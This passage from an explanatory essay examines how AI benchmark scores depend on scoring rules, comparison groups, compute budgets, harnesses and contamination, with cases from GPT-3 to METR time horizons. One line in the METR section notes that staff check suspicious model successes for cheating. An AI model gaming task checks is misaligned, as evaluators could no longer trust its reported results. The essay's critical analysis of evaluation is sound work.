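But their own comparison used two settings in 2020 and only one, a temperature of 0.7, in 2022. The result for the 22 prompts at the top of both lists differs greatly depending on which 2020 setting is the baseline.

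| Run | Success | Flawed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, temperature 0 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| 2020, temperature 0.7 | 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 2022, temperature 0.7 | 8 | 5 | 9 |

GPT-3 had become much worse compared with the top row, but had improved from 10% to 36% compared with the second. The second comparison is fairer because the temperature is the same, though other settings differed and Davis and Marcus knew which model they were marking. The new model also tended to write longer answers, and Davis and Marcus failed an answer if any part of it was clearly wrong. One reply about eating soup without a spoon failed only because it suggested asking for a fork.

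Marcus and Alexander agreed about more than their posts suggest. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the probability of a correct answer to any given example had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He denied that this amounted to understanding, and offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures within a day in GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Alexander turned down the bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected them to find many. He was talking about the success rate on old examples, while Marcus was talking about whether any failures remained.

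When GPT-4 came out in 2023, a LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that it solved 15 out of 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed. This was again a retest of failures only, but a perfect score is hard to explain by luck. In *Retroactively Validated Hype* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman named the pattern in which a company falsely claims that its AI can do something and the claim becomes true a year later. Published failures and rebuttals of claims therefore go out of date quickly.

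### Codex with one attempt and with a hundred

Computer code can be graded without a human judge, because a program can check whether another program works. In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, a GPT model trained further on public code. They wrote 164 short programming problems, each with automatic tests. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% and GPT-3 solved none. With a hundred attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one correct program for 70.2%.

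Both Codex figures come from the same model and the same problems. A sceptic could say that Codex got most simple exercises wrong, and an enthusiast could say that it could solve seven in ten. The two figures together also show that the problems varied widely in difficulty. If Codex had had a 28.8% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them within a hundred attempts. It failed all hundred attempts on about 49 problems, which puts its success rate on each of those below about 3%.

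Chen and colleagues also measured performance without tests to pick out the right program. An improved version, Codex-S, scored 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred. When it made many attempts but submitted only the one to which it had assigned the highest average probability per word, it scored 44.5%. Most of the gain from a hundred attempts therefore depended on the tests.

### Alexander's bet on pictures

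Alexander also made a bet in June 2022, about programs that generate images from written descriptions. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew well but mixed up which details belonged to which subject. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a slightly better model to fix this, while one of his readers, Vitor, thought it would take something close to general intelligence.

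Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reprints the terms. On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image model either bettor could use, and they would have it draw ten pictures for each of five prompts. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right "in every particular". Gwern, a writer known for early experiments with GPT-3, would settle any disagreement.

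These terms scored each prompt by the best of ten pictures. If all five prompts were equally hard, a model that drew each scene correctly in 6.7% of its pictures would have had an even chance of winning. For the same chance, it would have needed 50% if only the first picture for each prompt counted, and 93.3% if all ten had to be right. Alexander could also pick the best available model, so the bet took the maximum across models as well as across pictures. Vitor's argument was about whether models understood the descriptions, but the bet tested whether any available model could draw at least one correct picture for enough of the prompts.

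Three months later, Alexander declared victory in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Google's Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced the humans in the prompts with robots, and he judged that it had passed three prompts. Another Google model, Parti, had passed two and produced a correct picture for a third on its eleventh try, one more than the bet allowed.

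Readers disputed the pictures. Surge AI, a company that pays people to rate the output of AI systems, had ten raters judge each one. It also asked people to guess the prompts from the pictures, and nobody who saw the picture meant to show a robot farmer in a cathedral mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. Alexander accepted the verdict and agreed to wait. The table shows the results for the five prompts through the end of the bet.

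| Scene | Imagen, 2022, marked by Alexander | Imagen, 2022, marked by Surge | DALL-E 3, January 2024, correct pictures out of 10 | ChatGPT 4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil painting: in a factory, a man looks at a cat in a top hat | Pass | Pass | 9 | Pass |
| Pixel art: a farmer holds a red basketball inside a cathedral | Pass | Fail | 2 | Pass |
| Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail | Pass | Raters split 5–5 | 0 | Pass |
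| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that wears lipstick | Fail | Fail | 0 | Pass |
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that has a key in its mouth | Fail | Fail | 0 | Pass |
| *Prompts passed* | *3* | *1* | *2* | *5* |

Surge also showed 20 raters Imagen's pictures beside DALL-E 2's without saying which was which. They preferred DALL-E 2 on two prompts and Imagen on three, whereas Alexander had scored Imagen three and DALL-E 2 zero. Both results could be true, because best-of-10 scoring gave no credit for a picture that was nearly right, while the raters compared whole sets of pictures.

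The figures for DALL-E 3 come from *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (2024) by Edwin Chen, who ran Surge and had five raters mark every picture. DALL-E 3's success rate was 22%, its best-of-10 was 40% and its all-of-10 was zero. Midjourney failed with all 50 of its pictures. All ten of DALL-E 3's astronaut pictures failed, though two came close. Ten failures are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, so another ten pictures could have won Alexander the bet 17 months early. Many forecasters had expected him to win early. The community forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the question resolved "No".

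Even in late 2024, the number of prompts counted as successes depended on who judged the pictures. The LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* credited Google's Imagen 3 with four of the five prompts, based on only four pictures per prompt. Alexander looked at Imagen 3 pictures from that December and counted three successes.

On 1 June 2025 ChatGPT 4o got all five scenes right on its first try, and Gwern ruled that Alexander had won. Gwern accepted a red basketball whose colour was slightly doubtful because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Five successes in five first tries imply a success rate above 55% on such prompts, at 95% confidence, far stronger evidence than the contract required. Alexander wrote that the judges had been right to reject the earlier models, which had got some scenes right by coincidence.

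Marcus agreed that Alexander had won, but in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap* he denied that this proved mastery of "compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they or pictures like them could have entered the training data, a problem called contamination. Marcus asked 4o for a row of five characters on a stage, among them a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four consecutive times. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

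Alexander had found a failure himself, with a longer prompt about a fox. Long descriptions are harder to draw correctly, even when no single detail is hard, because every detail must be right. If a model gets each detail right 95% of the time, independently, it will get a whole scene right 77% of the time with five details and 36% of the time with twenty. Someone looking for a failure can keep adding details until the success rate is low enough to produce one.

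### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The same multiplication is central to a dispute about whether larger language models gain abilities without warning. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), when the score rose sharply. The score of Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion.

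Sudden jumps in ability matter for forecasts because, if they are real, a developer could test one model, find no sign of a dangerous ability, and then find it fully developed in the next.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo gave a different explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Researchers had usually scored these tasks by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. Suppose that an answer takes L steps, such as writing L digits, and that the model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the others. The chance that all L are right follows the all-of-k formula, with the steps of one answer in place of repeated attempts:

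exact match = p^L

For an answer with ten steps:

| Chance of getting each step right (p) | Average number of steps right out of 10 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

When a model's chance p of getting each of ten independent steps right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the average number of correct steps grows by less than a fifth, but exact match rises from 11% to 60%. A small test makes the start of the exact-match curve look even flatter. At p = 0.50, the model gets about one question in a thousand fully right, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

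The argument holds only if p itself rises smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues based this assumption on how training works. A model's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of −ln(p) over the words it has to predict, and it falls steadily as models grow. Since p is roughly e^(−loss), p should rise steadily too.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of score. For GPT-3 models doing multiplication and addition, replacing exact match with a score that counts wrong symbols turned the jump into a smooth climb. Keeping exact match but using many more questions showed that the small models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gave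 credit only if the right option had the highest probability. Choosing a harsh enough score also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any.

Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation in their paper. They had found that on several tasks the loss fell in small models whose scores had not yet risen, which supports it. But they doubted that it accounted for every jump, because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where the answer has only one step.

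Another reply is that exact match is often the score people care about. A sum with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong, and it is no use to somebody who needs the answer. The jump from 11% to 60% would be real for that user, even though a forecaster could have predicted it from p. The choice of p isn't neutral either. The rise from 0.80 to 0.95 looks modest as a share of correct steps, but it cuts the errors per step by a factor of four.

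Wei and colleagues reported one result that a change of scale cannot remove. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before the answer helps large models, but small models do no better, or even worse, than when they answer directly. Any score that ranks answers in the same order will show the curves for the two methods crossing. The crossing need not be sudden, but someone who tested the technique only on small models would have concluded that it did not work.

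Later work found jumps even with scores that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, even with these scores, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then improved. Schaeffer and a larger group conceded in 2024 that multiple-choice results remain hard to predict, because they depend on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options as well as on its probability for the right one.

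The evidence suggests that exact-match scoring exaggerated many of the jumps reported in 2022. The arithmetic jumps largely disappear under a finer score, but some others remain, and Du and colleagues' thresholds are visible only after models have crossed them.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report said that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers take to qualify, with a score of 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test takers. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the bottom 10%. The score rose by 40%, while the ranking rose by about 80 percentile points, because so many test takers score between 213 and 298.

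A percentile compares a score with the scores of a group of people, so it depends on who is in the group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile by comparing the same score of 298 with different groups of test-takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February | About 90th percentile | |
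| People who took it in July | Below 69th | About 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | About 62nd | About 42nd |
| People who passed | About 48th | About 15th |

OpenAI's published figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with people who took the bar exam in February. Most law school graduates take it in July, and many February test-takers have already failed once, so the February group's scores are lower. Among people who passed, the closest match to practising lawyers, GPT-4 ranked slightly below the middle overall, and about 85% of them scored higher on the essays.

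The essay marks were uncertain. Martínez noted that the researchers who marked GPT-4's essays had not followed the official marking procedure. He reproduced the multiple-choice score, but found that GPT-4 did significantly better when the prompt included worked examples than when it contained only the question.

GPT-4 still passed, since 298 is well above the pass mark in every state that uses that exam. But "top 10%" was a stronger claim about how it compared with lawyers, and the February test-takers were the wrong group for that comparison. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell raises a problem that a better comparison group would not solve. The makers of such exams assume that a candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. A high score is evidence that a person can do related work that the exam leaves out, but the same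 score from a language model may not be.

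## Same model, different score: test conditions, 2024 to 2026

Martínez could change GPT-4's bar exam percentile by changing the comparison group, but its score remained 298. From late 2024, scores also became less stable. OpenAI and its rivals began to sell reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and whoever runs the test decides how much of that working to pay for. The score also depends on which version of the model they run and what software they use with it. One model can therefore have several accurate scores on the same benchmark.

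### o3 at $26 and at $4,560 a puzzle

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the researcher François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The scores of OpenAI's models rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. That December, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles at two spending levels.

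| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

With the larger budget, o3 used about 172 times as much computing and made half as many errors. Each additional puzzle solved cost about $38,000, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle. o3 had no answer key to pick out a correct attempt, so its 87.5% is not a best-of-1,024 score like Codex's best-of-100. Chollet's team could only speculate about how o3 settled on an answer.

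The costs were estimates, since OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded the first estimate, $6,677 for running the smaller budget on 400 public puzzles. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, which raised the estimate for the same run to $66,772. The price it adopted in December 2025, $80 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), would lower it to about $8,900. The repricing mattered because ARC Prize's public ranking had a limit of $10,000 per run, and the run behind the 75.7% would have cost about $20,000 at the March price.

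In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found much lower scores. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model with less computing behind it. It had trained the preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and had not directly trained the released model on them. The name "o3" now covered all of these figures for the same 100 puzzles:

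| Model and setting | Score |
|---|---|
| Preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
| Preview, 6 samples | 75.7% |
| Released o3, high effort, counting only the 37 puzzles it answered | 82% |
| Released o3, medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, high effort, counting missing answers as wrong | About 30% |

At high effort, the released model usually timed out or returned nothing. It solved 82% of the puzzles it answered, but these were mostly easier ones, so ARC Prize kept the run off its ranking. The 82% is therefore an upper limit at best. Counting the unanswered puzzles as failures gives 30%, which is probably too low because a failed connection is little evidence of whether the model could solve the puzzle.

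The released o3 also scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version that came out in March 2025. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited that score to argue against human-level AI arriving very soon, on the grounds that people found such problems easy and models were making little or no progress on them. The score was correct, but models later improved, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

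### OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%

In December 2024 OpenAI also announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, the set of very difficult mathematics problems that Lizka used as an example, when most rival models scored about 2%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reported that on 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark, tested the released o3 and got about 10%.

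Much of the gap probably came from differences in the model and in how much computing it used. Dataconomy's *A o3 da OpenAI reivindicou 25%* (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, tied the 25% score to "aggressive" computing settings. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that ARC Prize said every released version of o3 was smaller than the one it had tested, and that Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the product for speed and everyday use. Epoch suspected that OpenAI had also used better software to control the model.

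The two tests also used different sets of questions, 180 problems for OpenAI's and 290 for Epoch's, but this cannot account for the whole gap in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If Epoch's newer set kept all the old problems, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every new one would still have scored 16%.

GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) points out that OpenAI's December chart also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. The company had put the higher figure, 25%, in the headline, and people who remembered only that one felt misled in April.

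Another reason for suspicion was that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the questions and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50, as Epoch disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the questions had not known this. The 25% score is some evidence against memorisation, since a model that had memorised 250 solutions would have scored far higher. OpenAI's and Epoch's results had already differed in the same way for a smaller model, o3-mini. The essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes OpenAI's figure of 32% for that model and a similar list of possible reasons from Epoch. Neither dispute is very informative about current models, as OpenAI's September 2026 launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the benchmark's hardest tier.

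### The best of 27 variants

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same curve as Elo's formula. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that the site let a few favoured companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

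Luck alone makes the best of many scores too high, as with Mac Hack's best performance rating over 18 tournaments. Suppose all 27 are equally good, and each measured rating is the true rating plus an independent, normally distributed random error. If Φ(z) is the chance that one error is smaller than z standard deviations, the chance that all 27 errors are smaller is Φ(z)^27.

| z | Chance that one version scores below z | Chance that all 27 do | Chance that the best exceeds z |
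|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 0.9% | 99% |
| 1.95 | 97.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 54% | 46% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 96% | 4% |

On average the best of the 27 lands 2.0 standard deviations above its true level, and the best of ten 1.5 above.

When a developer tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score, voting noise inflates that score by an amount that depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half its comparisons, n votes leave a standard error of roughly 347/√n rating points. With 3,000 votes per version, that is 6 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would look about 13 points too strong. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing ten variants raised the top score by about 100 points. Voting noise alone would produce that gain only if each variant had received about 30 votes. With many more votes, most of the gain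 would have to come from real differences in how much people like the variants.

LMArena, which operates the site, publicly replied that the simulation was like complaining that the best shooter in professional basketball scores above the league average. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, so that a company cannot simply report its highest result from private testing. If the variants differ and the company releases the best one, its users get a better model, and votes cast after the release carry no selection effect.

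The reply holds for a company that releases the model it tested. But GizmoTechGuru reports that in April 2025 Meta admitted it had advertised scores for a different version of its model from the one it gave developers. And a company that submits one version is still at a disadvantage to one that submits 27, whether the second company gains from noise or from having more models to choose from.

### The Illusion of Thinking

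Test conditions can also push a score down to zero. In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which newspapers and sceptics took as evidence that reasoning models do not reason. The Apple team chose four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one
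- a row of red and blue checkers that have to change sides
- stacks of blocks to rearrange
- a river crossing, in which a small boat has to carry pairs of people over without leaving anyone in forbidden company

The model had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list, with one illegal move counting as failure. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better while writing less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both scored zero.

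The scoring rule is exact match again, with a great many steps. Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk doubles the length of the list. If a model makes each move correctly with a fixed probability, independently of the others, its scores would be:

| Disks | Moves | 99.9% correct per move | 99.99% correct per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 97% |
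| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 0% | 4% |

A model that errs once in a thousand moves appears to collapse between eight disks and twelve, although its ability is the same at both sizes. The scores of zero were also imprecise, because the team ran each puzzle only 25 times, and 25 straight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 11%.

The best-known reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. Its human author, Alex Lawsen, said Claude Opus wrote most of it. The comment objected to the output limits, the inclusion of puzzles with no solution, and the use of solution length to measure difficulty.

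The first objection explains part of the result. The Apple team allowed 64,000 tokens per answer. If a move takes about ten tokens, a thirteen-disk solution takes about 82,000, so no model could have passed with thirteen or more disks. Reasoning also used up some of the allowance. But a ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, and accuracy began to fall at sizes too small for the limit to have mattered much.

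The second objection invalidates some of the river-crossing scores, because the puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. A model that correctly replied that no solution exists would have received a zero.

The solution to Tower of Hanoi is long but mechanical, while a short river-crossing puzzle can take much more searching. Lawsen asked models to write a program that prints the Hanoi moves rather than list them, and the models did well at 15 disks. This shows that they knew the procedure, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning than it may seem, because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

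Some of Apple's findings survived. One model solved Hanoi puzzles of 31 moves nearly every time yet failed a solvable river crossing of 11 moves, which neither output limits nor impossible puzzles can explain. Giving the models the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt did not help them carry it out. Nobody disputed that extra reasoning helped little on the easiest puzzles. The evidence supported the claim that the models of early 2025 were unreliable at long procedures and at some unfamiliar searches, but not the stronger claim of a fundamental limit. That claim would have needed an argument that better models would fail in the same way.

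### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports and requests from twelve open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code, and its change is checked with hidden tests. OpenAI introduced this version in August 2024 after people had checked the tasks, and most developers came to quote their scores on it when they released a model. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it was abandoning the benchmark.

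The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures belonged to the models or to the benchmark. It audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total. In at least 59.4% of those, the tests rejected solutions that worked. OpenAI gives these as percentages, and multiplying them out shows what they do to the score:

- 27.6% of 500 is 138 audited tasks.
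- 59.4% of 138 is about 82 flawed tasks.
- 82 of 500 is 16.4%, which leaves 83.6% of the benchmark.

If the flawed tests rejected every honest solution, a perfect programmer would have scored about 84%. The leading model's 80.9% would then be about 97% of the maximum, and that limit would explain most of the apparent slowdown. This is an extreme case, because a flawed test sometimes accepts a correct solution by chance, and a model can also pass by knowing the expected solution.

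OpenAI also found that the benchmark was contaminated. The bug reports and their fixes are public, so they had entered the training data, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Contamination raises scores while flawed tests lower them, but the two together are worse than either alone. If models can reach only about 84% without recalling the fixes, any gain beyond that is more likely to come from memorization than from better programming.

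OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks there were broken too. Epoch AI now labels the older benchmark "flawed". According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks and overhauled its test software in February 2026. A jump in Epoch AI's scores around that month therefore does not necessarily mean that the models improved.

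### ARC-AGI-3 and the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of colours and a list of allowed actions and has to discover the rules and the goal. The score for each level is the number of actions in a human baseline divided by the number the model takes, squared. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Because the score depends on the number of actions, the best model's 0.51% at launch is not the share of levels it finished.

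ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that every game is solvable by people. A score of 100%, however, requires matching the baseline everywhere. OpenAI estimated from the published game records that the average human tester scored 48%.

In July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol set a record of 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a sceptical essay, contrasted that score with the model's successes in mathematics. The score also puzzled OpenAI, because the model had solved a longstanding problem in graph theory. Three weeks later OpenAI published an explanation, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize's software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the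 software dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead of dropping it, as OpenAI's own products do. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much output.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, a system that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. With Schema, the same GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the same public games. Part of that score came from reruns: the researchers replayed every game that had scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Within a month, one model had scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same set of games.

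ARC Prize used plain software because a system built by hand for these games could score well through its designers' insight, which would show nothing about how the model handles something new. Giving every company the same minimal interface also lets readers compare their results, and ARC Prize thinks a truly general AI should be able to manage with it. OpenAI trained the model to rely on its earlier reasoning, and argues that a test that deletes this reasoning measures performance under conditions customers never encounter.

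These positions are compatible if scores from different set-ups are reported separately. ARC Prize has done this since September 2026, with a standard set-up, in which the model carries forward notes it selects, and an adapted one, in which the maker's own software preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's settings are general features with no game-specific knowledge built in, unlike Schema. A neutral interface can still be unfair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available from Anthropic.

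When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September, ARC Prize ran it both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, on games it does not publish. The scores are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
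| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Effort hardly changed the score with the adapted set-up but moved it by 45 points with the standard one. The standard runs also cost more, $26,000 to $50,000 against $17,000 to $23,000, because the model kept redoing work it had lost. OpenAI's launch page quoted 99.9%, from the adapted set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cited 62.7% in response, from the standard one. Each figure is the highest of six for its set-up, but picking the highest makes much difference only with the standard set-up.

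The hallucination rates on the launch page, which measure the share of answers with made-up facts, also changed. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the page from the same afternoon and found that Astra's rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI called the changes fixes meant to give its best estimate of the available model's performance. Astra made up facts about a third as often as Sol according to the original figures, and about a fifth as often according to the revised ones.

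ARC Prize's own list of results is easy to misread because it shows a single ARC-AGI-3 score for each model, and the scores appear to come from different set-ups. The July entries match the standard set-up, while GPT-6's 99.95% matches the adapted one. The list therefore shows OpenAI's models gaining 92 points in eight weeks. On the standard set-up alone they gained 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

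By late autumn the leading models scored close to the maximum in one column and well below it in the other. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's results of 4 December, gives the standard scores shown here, as well as the adapted scores for Gemini and GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2's adapted score comes from ARC Prize's list.

| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
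| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In November, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter had put Fable at 79% on the standard set-up, which leaves the order unchanged. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 11 points on the standard set-up, while OpenAI leads Anthropic by about two on the adapted one. Google is 31 points behind first place on the standard set-up but within three points of it on the adapted one. The adapted scores are the better guide for someone who will use these models through their makers' software, but they are now so close to 100% that they barely distinguish the three companies. The standard scores still do, partly because they reflect how well each model manages with only its own notes as memory.

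## Time horizons and the shape of the progress curve, 2025 to 2026

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, so a better model could not score higher. METR's time horizon has no maximum because it measures the length of the tasks a model can do. Since 2025 it has been central to arguments about whether AI progress is speeding up.

### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time-horizon method. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes its current form, which has four steps.

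1. METR collects tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. The 2026 suite has 228 of them in 79 families, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals do each task against the clock, typically about four people per task. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of tasks METR has no valid timings and uses an expert's estimate.
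3. Each model attempts each task several times without help. METR now makes six attempts per task, and its staff check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, and reads off the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic, the same S-shape that Elo's formula and Epoch AI's combined scale use. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time in minutes, then

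ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

where a and b are numbers that METR fits for each model. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's results for GPT-5: a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and of 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points imply that a is about 4.0 and b about 0.56. The same curve then gives GPT-5 a 94% chance on a five-minute task, 39% on a four-hour task and 26% on an eight-hour task.

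The hours in a time horizon are always the time a person would need for the task. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so stringing short tasks together does not make a longer one.

### Doubling times and margins of error

In March 2025 the leading model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and got nearly the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold a year before 2024, which means a doubling every 3.6 months instead of every 7.6. Some reports mix up the two periods. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon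 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot, which showed seven.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
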